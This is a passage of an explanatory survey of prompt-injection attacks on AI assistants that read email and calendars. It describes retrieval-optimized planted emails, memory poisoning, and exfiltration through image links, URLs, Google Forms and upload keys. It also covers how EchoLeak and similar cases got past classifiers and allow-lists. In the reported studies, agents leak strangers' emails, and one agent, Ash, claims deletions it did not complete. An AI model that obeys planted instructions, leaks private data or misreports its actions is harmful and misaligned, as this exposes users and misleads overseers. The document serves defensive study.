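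Nassi and colleagues also estimate the risk that would remain if a developer adopted their recommended defenses, which partly overlap with Google's. No scenario would then rate above medium. This estimate is fragile because it rests on assumed scores rather than a test. They assume that an attacker would now need a doctorate-level expert, a cluster of graphics processors, inside knowledge of the defenses and months of preparation. These assumptions lower the average likelihood score to 1.17, just under the limit of 1.2 for "unlikely". If any one of the six scores in that average were a point higher, the six worst threats would again be rated high.

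The Miggo case suggests that such assumptions can be too hopeful. Its planted text named Saturday, July 19, which fits the 2025 calendar, so the test probably took place around the time Google finished its repairs. The attackers needed a few plain sentences and no graphics processors. The security expert Bruce Schneier had concluded from the earlier attacks that there is an endless supply of prompt injections, that there is no way to block them as a class, and that a real solution needs new basic science (*Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants*, 2025).

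### Whether the assistant fetches the planted text

Ten years of email do not fit into a model's input, so an assistant has to select. One common method is search by meaning. A program called an embedding model turns each message into a long list of numbers, which we can treat as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. Messages about similar things get arrows that point in similar directions. The software turns the user's question into an arrow *q* in the same way and scores each message *d* by the cosine of the angle between them:

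sim(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*d*‖)

The score runs from −1 to 1, and the assistant reads only the few messages with the highest scores. If it reads five, a planted email has no effect when five genuine ones score higher.

Getting a search to return malicious text is a real obstacle for attackers, and many earlier experiments skipped it. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) reports that some had the user ask explicitly about the latest email, which was the malicious one, and others built a collection in which only one text was malicious. The researchers tested retrieval on 11 standard document collections, one with 8.8 million passages. When they planted ordinary malicious text and asked natural questions, the search never returned it.

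The attack then splits the planted text into two parts, one with the instructions and one that only raises the retrieval score. An automated search finds the second part by testing candidates on the embedding model, and it needs no access to the model's internals or the victim's documents. About ten tokens (words or pieces of words) were enough to make retrieval almost certain on all 11 collections and with eight embedding models. With OpenAI's embedding models, the cost was as low as $0.21 per question.

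In a full test, the user asked a system of several agents to summarize emails on a common topic, which many genuine messages in the mailbox also discussed. In about 80% of trials, one planted email led GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to run a program that sent out the user's SSH keys, which are files used to log in to remote servers. An assistant that cannot run programs would not be open to this theft, but the retrieval part of the attack would work the same way.

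Each optimized text targets a particular query, so the attacker still has to guess what the user will ask. Guessing is hard for a company archive but easier for a personal assistant, because its users tend to ask similar questions, such as what meetings they have tomorrow or which bills are unpaid.

A personal assistant does much of its work without searching by meaning. It lists tomorrow's events by date and opens new mail in order of arrival. Miggo's invitation did not have to be optimized for retrieval because Gemini loaded the relevant events anyway. Chang, Bao and colleagues criticize experiments built around the "latest email" as idealized. They are right about searches through an archive, but an always-on assistant that processes every new message works as those experiments assumed. The retrieval barrier therefore protects users mainly against planted text that is old or buried in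 a large collection.

### Plain requests from strangers

Some attacks contain no planted instructions in any technical sense, because a stranger simply asks the assistant for something.

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six agents with the OpenClaw software and invited 20 AI researchers to interact with them for two weeks and try to break them. Each agent had an owner, a virtual machine, an email account and access to a chat server where other people could write to it. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, and two on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

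One researcher asked Ash, an agent he did not own, for help with some lost emails. He rejected its suggestions, accused it of a privacy breach and said that time was running out. Then he asked for a table of all emails since the previous day, saying it would be faster to filter a list. Ash sent him 124 records with senders and subjects, most of which had nothing to do with him. When he asked for the text as well, Ash sent him the contents of nine emails unrelated to him.

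In the second case, the researchers filled the mailbox of a fictional owner, Danny, with invented personal data. His agent, Jarvis, refused a direct request for the Social Security number in an email. But when asked to list recent emails and then provide their text, it returned that number and a bank account number, both unredacted.

The two Claude agents also did most of what a stranger asked, including running commands and transferring files. One of them treated a researcher's request to arrange a meeting with its owner as suspicious and refused, but revealed the owner's private email address during the exchange.

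The agents refused some requests, such as those for their own configuration files, and they recognized at least one attempt at manipulation. They seem to have judged requests largely by how alarming they looked. A request to forward an email looks like routine office work, even if the email contains a Social Security number that would be alarming to ask for directly.

In this study, Shapira and colleagues set out to show that the failures exist and did not try to measure how often such requests succeed. They also gave the agents almost no restrictions and let strangers chat with them, which most consumer assistants do not allow. But strangers can have the same kind of conversation, more slowly, with any assistant that answers email for its user. A filter that looks for hidden text or suspicious commands would not flag a request like "could you resend me last week's thread?"

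### How one email affects later sessions

The attacks described so far end when the conversation does, unless the planted text gets into the assistant's long-term memory. Suppose a fraudulent email leads the assistant to save a false bank account number for a supplier. Three weeks later, the user asks it to prepare the supplier's payment, and the assistant uses the saved number.

Some systems label text by origin and restrict what untrusted text can cause the assistant to do. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues explain how memory can defeat this otherwise effective defense. If the assistant saves an outsider's claim to memory without the label, it will treat the claim as trusted in a later session.

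Zhang and colleagues built a test of the whole process, called WhisperBench. Each of its 108 cases has an inbox with one malicious email among harmless ones, a false memory that the attacker wants to plant, and an ordinary question that the user asks in a later session. The false memories are facts or preferences that could lead to harm in areas such as health, money and computer security. An attack counts as a success only if the assistant saves the false memory, its visible reply gives the user no hint of this, and the memory changes its answer to the later question.

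The attacker in this test can send only one email and gets no feedback. Zhang and colleagues trained a small language model to write the emails, using 52 of the cases and a simulated assistant, then tested it on the other 56. They ran each test in two ways. In foreground use, the user asks the assistant to check the mail and reads its reply. In background use, a timer starts the check while the user is away.

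| Model | Full success, background | Full success, foreground |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 91.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.5% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.4% | 71.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 78.6% | 21.4% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 75.0% | 42.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.4% | 48.2% |

OpenAI and Anthropic have both released newer models since. The selection of cases also somewhat favors the attacker. Zhang and colleagues began with 200 candidates and kept only those in which the false memory, when inserted by hand, changed the behavior of an assistant running GPT-5.4. This filter makes sense for a study of how memories get planted, but an attacker planting an arbitrary lie should expect to succeed less often.

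The attacker's skill mattered a lot. Five simple handwritten attacks never fully succeeded against GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, though the crudest of them worked in 78.6% of background cases against Grok. The trained model's emails also worked against assistants that were not used in its training, and against a different kind of memory. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the memory files with a searchable database, the attack on GPT-5.4 still succeeded in 85.7% of background cases.

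Background use is more dangerous because the assistant often sends no message after a routine check, so the user has nothing to notice. MiniMax saved the false memory in 98.2% of cases, more often than any other model, but its foreground figure is low because it tends to include its working notes in the reply, where the user can read about the saved memory. Zhang and colleagues infer that these attacks may become harder to spot as models learn to show less of their work.

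Another test used a cautious user, who ends the request by asking the assistant to list what it checked and what it did. With GPT-5.4 in OpenClaw, full success fell from 75.0% to 1.8%. The assistant still saved the false memory in 67.9% of cases, but it nearly always disclosed something that could alert the user. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, full success fell only to 23.2%. Asking for a list of actions takes little effort and is probably a good habit, but it doesn't protect the checks that run overnight.

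The note's effect also depends on where it is saved. OpenClaw loads certain files into every session, including the main memory file and the assistant's own operating instructions. A false memory in one of these files is present in every later conversation, while one in a dated log has an effect only if a later search finds it.

### Removing a planted memory

A user has to find a false memory before removing it. OpenClaw stores memory in text files that a person can open, but few users will go looking for them on a server. Reading memories stored in a database may require special tools. Even when a user reads the notes, a false line about a supplier's bank account looks like any other unless the assistant recorded where it came from. Zhang and colleagues recommend recording the origin of memories, logging every change, and asking for confirmation of sensitive entries.

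Deleting the line from one file may not be enough. Shapira and colleagues saw this when Ash publicly posted the names of six researchers and one of the researchers demanded that it delete the names. Ash removed them from its memory file and daily logs and told him that the record was gone. But the current session still contained the whole conversation, and Ash later acknowledged in a private chat that it knew him. Another time, Ash reported deleting an email when it had only wiped its local mail setup, and its owner could still see the email in the mailbox.

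A thorough cleanup therefore covers several places:

1. Every file or database that the assistant can write to, including its own instructions.
2. Any open session, which the user has to end so that the old text does not carry over.
3. The original email, invitation or document. If it stays where it is, the next routine check may plant the memory again.
4. Whatever the assistant has produced from the false memory in the meantime, such as other notes, calendar entries and drafts.

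The last of these is the hardest because an assistant bases new notes partly on old ones. The false bank account might appear in a summary of the supplier's terms and then in a payment reminder, each worded differently, so a search for the original sentence would miss them. Restoring the whole memory from a copy made before the attack would be more reliable, but it would also erase everything true that the assistant has learned since the copy was made. It is only possible if such a copy exists and the user knows when the attack happened.

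### Attacks outside the laboratory

None of the attacks in this section has a known victim. Nassi and colleagues used their own accounts, Miggo's target was part of a test, and Zhang and colleagues used invented users on an isolated mail server. Shapira and colleagues studied agents that were live and reachable, but the attackers were researchers who had agreed to take part. Researchers also carried out the attacks on Manus and Muse described earlier.

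In this literature, "real-world" can mislead because it often means only that the product was real. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues analyze six "real-world" vulnerabilities, all publicly documented attacks on deployed systems. Chang, Bao and colleagues cite EchoLeak, in which a single email could extract private data, as a real-world incident that confirms the threat. EchoLeak is listed in the public catalog of software vulnerabilities, but a listing shows only that a product had a flaw, not that a criminal used it.

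The demonstrations show that the attacks worked on products that millions of people use, and that they required few resources. They provide very little evidence of how many people have suffered one. Nassi and colleagues list the small number of known cases as one reason the industry has rated the risk as low. OpenAI's similar observation, mentioned earlier, is now more than a year old.

The lack of known victims is somewhat reassuring, because people usually notice large-scale theft of money when they check their accounts. It is much weaker evidence against theft of information. Someone in the position of Miggo's target would have seen a correct-looking answer and one extra calendar entry. If a competitor later turned out to know about the meetings, few people would suspect an invitation they had never opened. Providers are best placed to look for victims, because they can check their logs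 for the message an assistant read just before it did something its user had not asked for.

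## How private data gets out

An attacker who gets planted text to the model still needs the assistant to send private data somewhere the attacker can read it. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three capabilities that together make this theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. If an assistant lacks any one of them, a stranger cannot use it to steal data in this way. A single mailbox connector that can read and send mail provides all three.

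| If the assistant has no... | Theft fails because... | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | there is nothing to take | False answers, biased recommendations, unwanted messages or purchases in the user's name |
| Untrusted content | outsiders cannot give it instructions | The model's own mistakes, or a user who pastes in an attacker's text |
| Way out | the data stays where it is | Deleted mail or events, false answers, false lines in long-term memory |

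A user can give an assistant untrusted content by accident. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal test in which a researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt for Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The employee ran it, and in 24 of 25 repetitions Claude sent cloud account credentials to an outside address.

Preventing data from leaving the account does not prevent damage inside it. An attacker can still make the assistant delete a contract or save a false memory, such as the wrong bank account number for the supplier in the earlier example.

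Even so, Willison considers the way out generally the easiest of the three to remove. This seems right for a personal assistant, which is of little use without private data and receives untrusted content whenever a stranger sends an email. Companies have mostly reached the same conclusion. Willison lists 14 earlier cases of this kind of theft, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to its Operator agent in February 2025, and says the vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the way out. However, it is difficult to find every way out in advance.

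### The exits

An exit is any action whose result the attacker can see. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, a help page for a restrictive ChatGPT setting, advises administrators not to let an assistant change anything in an outside service unless they are confident that an attacker cannot see the effect.

The most obvious way for private data to get out is in a message the assistant sends. An attacker might ask the assistant to forward password-reset emails and then delete them so that the user never sees them. PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration in OpenAI Agent Builder via MCP* describes an attack in which a hostile entry in a web form led an automated sales agent to email customer records to the attacker. A filter based on a language model failed to stop it.

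An assistant that can send email only to its own user can still leak data. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email its user without approval, and Willison explains how researchers exploited this in May 2026. When the user opened the email, the mail program requested an image from an outside website, and that request carried links the attacker could use to download the user's files.

An assistant can leak private data by opening a web page, because a web address can carry data. The part after the site's name goes to the site's server, which normally records it in a log. If a misled assistant adds a client's name to the end of an address and opens it, the site's owner can read the name in the log, even if the page is blank. Allowing an assistant to browse but not write therefore doesn't prevent this kind of leak. In *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection*, Yang, Na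 and Choi (2026) extracted a made-up birthday from ChatGPT 5.2 this way in February 2026.

An assistant can leak private data without involving the user's own computer. ShadowLeak, a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, allowed a hostile email to make the tool search a connected Gmail account and send what it found to an attacker's website. The news site The Record reported that OpenAI's servers made the request to that website, so the customer's network had no record of it. Researchers told OpenAI about the flaw in June 2025 and OpenAI fixed it in early August, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

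Images are a particularly convenient way to get private data out. Many assistants format their answers in Markdown, a notation in which a short line of text stands for an image at a given web address. The app that displays the answer requests the image immediately. If the model has put private data in the address, that data is sent to the server at that address as the user starts reading. The image can be a single grey pixel, so the user may not notice it.

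An ordinary link leaks data only when someone clicks it. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, found in February 2024, that let an attacker hide data from the user's inbox in a link as invisible characters and then prompt the user to click it. Chat apps such as Telegram and Slack can remove the need for a click, because they request the linked page to generate a preview. PromptArmor found that OpenClaw, when used through Telegram, was exposed to this in its default configuration.

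Data can also be sent to a reputable service, where the attacker collects it later. In the Gemini case, it was put in a new calendar event. Web forms and file uploads work similarly, and they are harder to block because the request goes to a company that the assistant has good reasons to contact.

### EchoLeak, Superhuman and Claude Cowork

Three well-documented cases show how data can leave an assistant that already restricts its destinations.

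| Case | Where the instructions were | Permitted service | What decided who received the data | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak (disclosed June 2025) | An email | A Microsoft Teams service that fetches web pages | The address passed to that service | Microsoft changed its servers |
| Superhuman (January 2026) | An unopened email | The Google domain that hosts both documents and forms | The form named in the address | Superhuman disabled the features, then patched them |
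| Claude Cowork (January 2026) | A document the user had added | Anthropic's file-upload service | The account key in the request | Anthropic now accepts only the session's own key |

Aim Security found the EchoLeak vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot and reported it in January 2025. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) traces how the attack got past three safeguards. The attacker's email read like a routine business request to its human recipient, so Microsoft's classifier for planted instructions let it through. When an employee later asked Copilot a work question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal material and wrote an answer that included an image whose address contained the most sensitive data Copilot had found. Microsoft's software normally removed outside links from answers, but it missed a less common way of writing them.

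The last safeguard was a content security policy, which limits the domains a browser may load images from. The policy did not allow the attacker's domain, but it did allow a Teams service that fetches any web address on request, and this service passed the data to the attacker's server.

The employee had to ask Copilot a question but did not have to click on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025 without requiring any action from customers. It rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's vulnerability database rated it 7.5. The flaw is not known to have been used against real customers.

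Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection taking data from an AI system in real use. The 14 earlier cases on Willison's list make that claim doubtful. Rehberger had also told OpenAI in early 2023 about a data theft that needed no click, according to *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on his blog, Embrace The Red. EchoLeak is better evidence that several separate filters can all fail against one email.

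The Superhuman attack, which exposed the legal and medical emails mentioned earlier, was simpler. The company's content security policy allowed images from docs.google.com, which also hosts Google Forms. Anyone can create a form there, and a link to it can contain prefilled answers. Opening the link or loading it as an image submits those answers. PromptArmor, the security company that found the flaw, obtained the full text of several emails and parts of more than 40 others, each time from a single response by the assistant.

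PromptArmor sent its report on a Friday night in December 2025, and Superhuman switched off the vulnerable features the following Monday. An attacker could have had the data sent directly to their own server instead of through the form, because Superhuman's assistant could open any web address when it searched for information.

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, runs code in a virtual machine that can contact only a few domains. In PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, a user connects a folder of property records and adds a document found online. The document contains hidden instructions and the attacker's API key, a string that identifies an account to a service. Claude then uploads the largest file in the folder to the attacker's Anthropic account without asking the user for approval.

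The virtual machine allowed this because Cowork has to contact Anthropic to work. Rehberger had reported the same weakness in Anthropic's chat product before Cowork existed, and PromptArmor says Anthropic acknowledged the problem but did not fix it. The demonstration used Haiku, a small model, but PromptArmor also got the larger Opus 4.5 to leak customer records through the same upload service.

### Permitted domains and permitted recipients

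In all three cases the software checked that the domain was on the list, but nobody checked the part of the request that determined who would receive the data: an address passed along to Teams, the identity of a form, or an account key. Permitting a domain can therefore let data reach recipients who were never approved, especially on the large services that almost every list includes, because anyone can open an account there.

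Anthropic came to the same view after the Cowork case. It had thought of its allow-list as a filter on destinations and now describes it as a "capability grant", meaning that permission to contact a domain also permits using everything the domain offers. It fixed the problem by adding a small program inside the virtual machine that inspects requests to Anthropic and rejects any that carry a key other than the one issued for that session.

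This fix checks the recipient, which Anthropic can do because it runs both the assistant and the upload service and issues the keys. Few other companies have that control. A company whose assistant contacts Google Forms usually can't tell who owns a particular form, so it may have to block forms altogether.

Lists of permitted domains also go out of date. In a September 2025 case described by Willison, Salesforce still permitted images from a domain whose registration had expired. Researchers registered the domain and received customers' data. The default list for Antigravity, Google's programming tool, included a website built to record incoming requests and show them to whoever set up the page.

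Publishing a flaw in one company's product does not ensure that other companies check their own for it. PromptArmor published the Superhuman flaw on January 12, 2026. On April 21 it told OpenAI that the same Google Forms route worked on Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and office work, when a user asked for help with their email. PromptArmor's *Codex Exfiltrates Connector Data* says that OpenAI has since fixed it.

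### Checking each link

The simplest way to stop private data from leaking through images is not to load images from outside sources. Microsoft did roughly this for its Bing chatbot in May 2023, after Rehberger reported the problem. The user loses some pictures, but images can no longer leak data, whatever the model writes. An assistant that does research on the web still has to open pages, so it needs a rule about which ones it may open.

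Limiting an assistant to a list of well-known sites would not be enough to stop data leaks. Many of these sites offer redirects, which are addresses that immediately send the visitor to another site. If the software checks only the first domain, an attacker can route the request through a trusted site to their own. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) adds that strict lists produce frequent warnings, which train people to click through without thinking.

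OpenAI therefore checks whether the exact address was already public. A crawler, a program that collects web pages for a search index, records addresses without access to anyone's conversations. If the index contains the address, the agent opens it automatically. An address that the model has just built from a user's email will not be there, so the software has the agent try another site or shows the user a warning with the full address.

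This blocks the direct route, but the assistant's choice between public addresses can still carry information. Suppose an attacker has *N* pages in the index and can see which one the assistant opens on each of *k* visits. The attacker can distinguish up to *N*ᵏ messages. With ten pages, one for each digit, a six-digit sign-in code takes six visits. With 1,000 pages it takes two, because 1,000² is a million. An email of 2,000 characters would need about 2,000 visits if each visit conveyed one character.

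The check is a large improvement because it limits attackers to slowly extracting short facts instead of stealing whole mailboxes, but those facts can include sign-in codes. Rehberger notes on Embrace The Red that OpenAI acknowledges this gap in its paper, and that requests may arrive out of order or not at all if the browser has saved a copy of the page. He suggests refusing to open the same address twice in a session, which would slow the leak further.

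Anthropic's rule for Claude's chat product was different but had a similar gap. Claude could open an address only if the user had typed it, a search had returned it, or it appeared on a page that Claude had already opened. In July 2026 Willison reported that Ayush Paul had used that last permission to lead Claude through a website letter by letter. Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then stopped Claude from following links on pages it had fetched.

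Such a check also protects only the products that use it. Rehberger warned that some OpenAI developers might not know about the link check, and noted that an earlier version was missing from the company's Mac and iPhone apps. The Codex flaw supports his warning. Three months after OpenAI published its check in January 2026, Codex still loaded a form address filled with someone's email, even though that address could not have been in a public index.

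A mail assistant would probably also trigger more warnings than a research tool. Parcel tracking pages, e-tickets and shared documents often have a web address created for one person, which a public crawler should never have visited. The check can't easily distinguish these addresses from ones that contain stolen data, so the user has to decide whether they are safe.

### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI also offers Lockdown Mode, a setting that disables some features to block more of the ways private data can get out. The company announced it in February and began offering it to personal accounts, including free ones, in June (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI Help*).

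With Lockdown Mode on, ChatGPT reads only saved copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live request to an outside site. It does not fetch images from the web, and Deep Research and agent mode are off. On personal accounts, Lockdown Mode also blocks both live access to outside services and changes to data in connected apps when these conflict with its protections. The software enforces these limits, so they do not depend on the model detecting an attack.

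OpenAI acknowledges that Lockdown Mode leaves some risks. Text planted in a saved web page or an uploaded file can still cause a wrong answer, and some combinations of connected apps may still leak data. The setting doesn't affect network access in Codex. It also leaves long-term memory on, so it may not stop a false memory from being saved. Users can turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat, which is convenient, but protection then depends on users remembering which chats are sensitive.

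OpenAI says the mode is not for everyone and recommends it to people who handle sensitive data, which includes most people who connect a mailbox. But few of them are likely to leave it on, because it stops the assistant from acting in other services or looking anything up live, and those abilities are most of what distinguishes it from a chatbot.

### Closed lists of destinations

A closed list allows only a fixed set of recipients. *The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) compared this approach with defenses designed to recognize attacks. The test agent summarized a web page controlled by an attacker while holding a secret code that it was allowed to send to only one trusted server. The secret was invented, and the agent's tools recorded the actions it attempted without carrying them out.

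Ten types of openly worded attack never worked on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Rahman and Kim then reworded the theft as a routine technical step, such as filling in a required field. Across eight versions, GPT-4o leaked the secret in 40% of trials, and in 31.9% when they repeated the experiment. These averages are a poor guide to how often a real attack would work, because individual versions ranged from 0% to 100% and an attacker can keep using the best one. For one effective trick, trying three wordings at random gave about a 96% chance that at least one would work.

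The defenses that depended on recognizing something were unreliable:

- Telling the model not to transmit the secret "in any form" cut the rate from 31.9% to 0%. Naming the forbidden behaviors without that phrase left it at 48.8%.
- A filter that searched outgoing data for the secret failed when the model wrote the secret backwards. An improved filter could undo several such encodings, but it missed one that Rahman and Kim had not prepared it for in every trial.

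A closed list also brings the leak rate to 0%, whatever it was before. Without any defense, the rate was 21.2% on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model that Rahman and Kim used to compare defenses. They point out that the zero follows from the definitions, because a leak meant sending the secret to any server but the trusted one, and the list blocks that. Separating the part of the system that plans from the part that reads web pages also brought the rate to 0%.

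The list's advantage is that it doesn't depend on what the data contains, so new wordings and encodings make no difference. But the trusted server in this test had no redirects, public forms or accounts that an attacker could open, so the test doesn't cover the weakness that EchoLeak, Superhuman and Cowork shared.

Rahman and Kim also tried some of the reworded attacks on the ChatGPT product, and none of the 48 valid attempts succeeded. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be as high as 7.4%. They used no connector and checked only whether the secret appeared in the reply, so the result is weak evidence about the security of an assistant that can send mail.

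A mail assistant can rarely be restricted to a closed list of recipients, because people often need to email someone new. When a new client asks Petra, the freelance translator, for a quote, her assistant has to reply to an address it has never seen. If the list includes everyone who has written to her, an attacker can join it by sending an email. Limiting it to her saved contacts would make every new client wait for her approval, and would not stop an attacker who takes over a contact's account. Allowing whole domains would not help, because allowing gmail.com would let the assistant write to anyone with a Gmail account.

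Rahman and Kim acknowledge that a closed list also blocks legitimate traffic, and they did not measure how often real tasks could work with one. Some of an assistant's tasks probably could. A morning briefing, for example, goes only to the user, so the list can contain just the user's address. The mail program must also not load outside images in the briefing, since that was how data left Copilot Cowork.

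## How well models and filters resist

A closed list of recipients limits whom an assistant can write to, even when an email has misled the model. An assistant that has to answer new clients can't depend on such a list alone, so companies also use two defenses that judge each case. They train the model to ignore instructions in the material it reads, and they add classifiers, separate programs that estimate whether a text or a proposed action is part of an attack.

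### Training the model

Developers attack the model during training and reward it for continuing the user's task. The hard part is finding attacks that the model does not already resist. OpenAI trained other language models to find multi-step attacks against the agent in its Atlas browser, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Hardens ChatGPT Atlas Against Prompt Injection Attacks*. When these models find a new type of attack, OpenAI trains the agent to resist it and uses records of the attack to improve its monitoring.

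A trained model processes the email together with the user's request, so it can detect a mismatch if the user asked for a summary and the email contains a request for payment. But the email also affects the model's output, so a well-written one can influence how the model compares the two.

Training can also have unwanted side effects. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) compared Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, with SecAlign, a version with extra training against prompt injection. The user asked only for a summary of some work emails, so the assistant should not have sent anything. When an email claimed that the assistant had permission to reply, Llama replied in 54.0% of cases and SecAlign in 88.2%. The rates were almost as high when the email did not claim this.

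SecAlign was also worse at warning the user. In a test with 4,300 attacks written by people, neither model sent the email that the attacker wanted. Llama flagged 89.8% of the attacks as suspicious, while SecAlign flagged 54.6%. Both models are much weaker than those in current assistants, so these rates are weak evidence about Muse or Claude. The results do show that a model can learn to ignore typical attack phrasing without learning what its user has allowed.

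### Adding classifiers

A classifier can check what goes into the model or what comes out. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes using both kinds together, which Anthropic calls "auto mode". Probes inspect each tool result before the model acts on it and flag text that looks like a planted instruction. A second classifier checks the model's tool calls and blocks those that seem dangerous.

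An input classifier often sees the email without the user's request. To test how much this matters, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in a single clause. One email in each pair claimed that the assistant already had authority to act, and the other said something harmless, such as that an automated reply would be fine. They gave the emails to two versions of Prompt Guard, Meta's classifier for planted instructions, and measured how often each version rated a random email claiming authority as more suspicious than a random harmless one. The two versions scored 0.43 and 0.59, where guessing would score 0.5.

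The test is hard for Prompt Guard because both clauses are polite office prose and nothing in the email shows whether the user gave permission. The scores therefore don't mean that the classifier misses half of all attacks, although attackers can also write in this style.

A classifier that checks actions may miss harmful ones that look routine. It may stop an assistant from sending forty emails to an unknown address but let it create a calendar event, which was the harmful action in the Gemini calendar case.

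OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) gives an example of an attack that input filters usually miss. The attacker sends an email that appears to follow up on a meeting about a company restructuring. Among ordinary tasks, the attacker asks for an employee's name and address and claims that the recipient's assistant has full authorization to submit them to a compliance system. OpenAI compares catching such an email to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

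In the post, one attack from 2025 worked 50% of the time when tested with one request that suited it well, in which the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails and check every source about a new employee process. This is not a general success rate for attacks on ChatGPT. OpenAI says that most attacks it knows of fail because the model refuses, and that its link check is meant to stop the rest.

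### Current success rates

Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 in several settings before its release in September. In the table below, "screen control" means the agent operates a computer through its windows and buttons. The last column shows results with auto mode added in the browser test and only the probes added in the others.

| Setting | Attacks | Attempts per scenario | Success without these safeguards | Success with them |
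|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | Fixed, developed against an older Claude model | 10 | 2.64% of attempts; 10 of 110 scenarios | 0% of attempts; 0 of 110 scenarios |
| Screen control | Adaptive | 200 | 0.07% of attempts; 2 of 14 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts; 2 of 14 scenarios |
| Coding, older attacker | Adaptive | 200 | 9.26% of attempts; 31 of 40 scenarios | 2.05% of attempts; 18 of 40 scenarios |
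| Coding, newer attacker | Adaptive | 200 | 56.87% of attempts; 38 of 40 scenarios | 12.80% of attempts; 36 of 40 scenarios |

The coding figures are high partly because of an unrelated safeguard. A filter meant to stop people from using Fable 5.1 for hacking sends suspicious requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the newer attacker, about 64% of requests went to Opus 4.8, and all the successful attacks were among them. Fable 5.1 answered the other 2,826 requests and followed none of the planted instructions. This result probably overstates Fable 5.1's resistance somewhat, since the filter may have diverted the most aggressive attacks.

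None of these settings is a mailbox, and the closest comparison is a benchmark that includes agents that use tools. The security company Gray Swan created it with the UK AI Security Institute and others, collecting attacks from public competitions and keeping 1,804 that worked well across different models. Single attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time. Given 15 attempts, an attacker succeeded 1.0% of the time overall and 0.0% of the time in the tool-use scenarios. The attacks are fixed, so the benchmark measures resistance to known attacks.

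The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%. Google's Gemini 4 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came out after that test and may do better. VentureBeat noted in May that other developers, unlike Anthropic, did not break down their results by setting. Users therefore have little basis for comparing Muse or Dots with Claude, and a company that publishes more failures doesn't necessarily have a weaker product.

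Anthropic has also released newer models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reports that Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model for quick, repetitive work, has also improved. A company might well choose a cheap model to read every incoming email. Fable 5.2 replaced Fable 5.1 on November 9, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so the figures in the table are one version old.

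The studies that did use email are closer to the setting that matters here, but they tested older models. The newest models may not do as badly as those in the memory test described earlier. However, a low attack success rate in a browser test does not show that a model will recognize a false claim in a business email.

### When attackers adapt

Researchers used to test many defenses with a fixed list of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues instead tuned their attacks to each of 12 published defenses. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although researchers had originally reported attack success rates near zero for most of them.

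Testing has improved since then. Anthropic now runs adaptive attackers against its models and publishes the number of attempts, and OpenAI trains its own attackers. Some results have also improved a great deal. In February, single attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 in a screen-control test succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, according to VentureBeat. The September figure for Fable 5.1 was 0.07%, although the attacks may have been different.

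Even so, a low attack success rate can rise sharply against a stronger attacker. Gray Swan's older coding attacker succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.68% of attempts. Its newer one, with longer and more varied training, succeeded in 90.93% against the same model in the same 40 scenarios. Adding the probes reduced the newer attacker's success rate to 18.21%. Anthropic considers this attacker unrealistically strong because it practices on the scenarios used in the test.

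Success rates against Opus 5 also rose in newer tests with fixed attacks, though by less. In July, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported a success rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios and 2.0% after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. By September, Gray Swan had added 670 attacks, and the success rate after 15 attempts was 4.8%. In Anthropic's new browser test, attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in seven of 110 scenarios with the safeguards off and in none with auto mode on.

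Combining defenses helps less if they miss the same attacks. In the newer coding test, the probes cut attackers' success rate against Opus 5 by about four-fifths. Against Sonnet 5, which resisted much better on its own, they cut it by only about a fifth, from 19.47% to 15.76%. Most attacks that could mislead Sonnet 5 could apparently get past the probes too. So multiplying two layers' failure rates, as if they were independent, can make the combination look much safer than it is.

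Resistance also depends on how persistent the attacker is. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three secrets in a chatbot's standing instructions and had an automated attacker try to extract them. The attacker tried ten attacks in each round, then rewrote the best ones and tried again, for up to 500 rounds.

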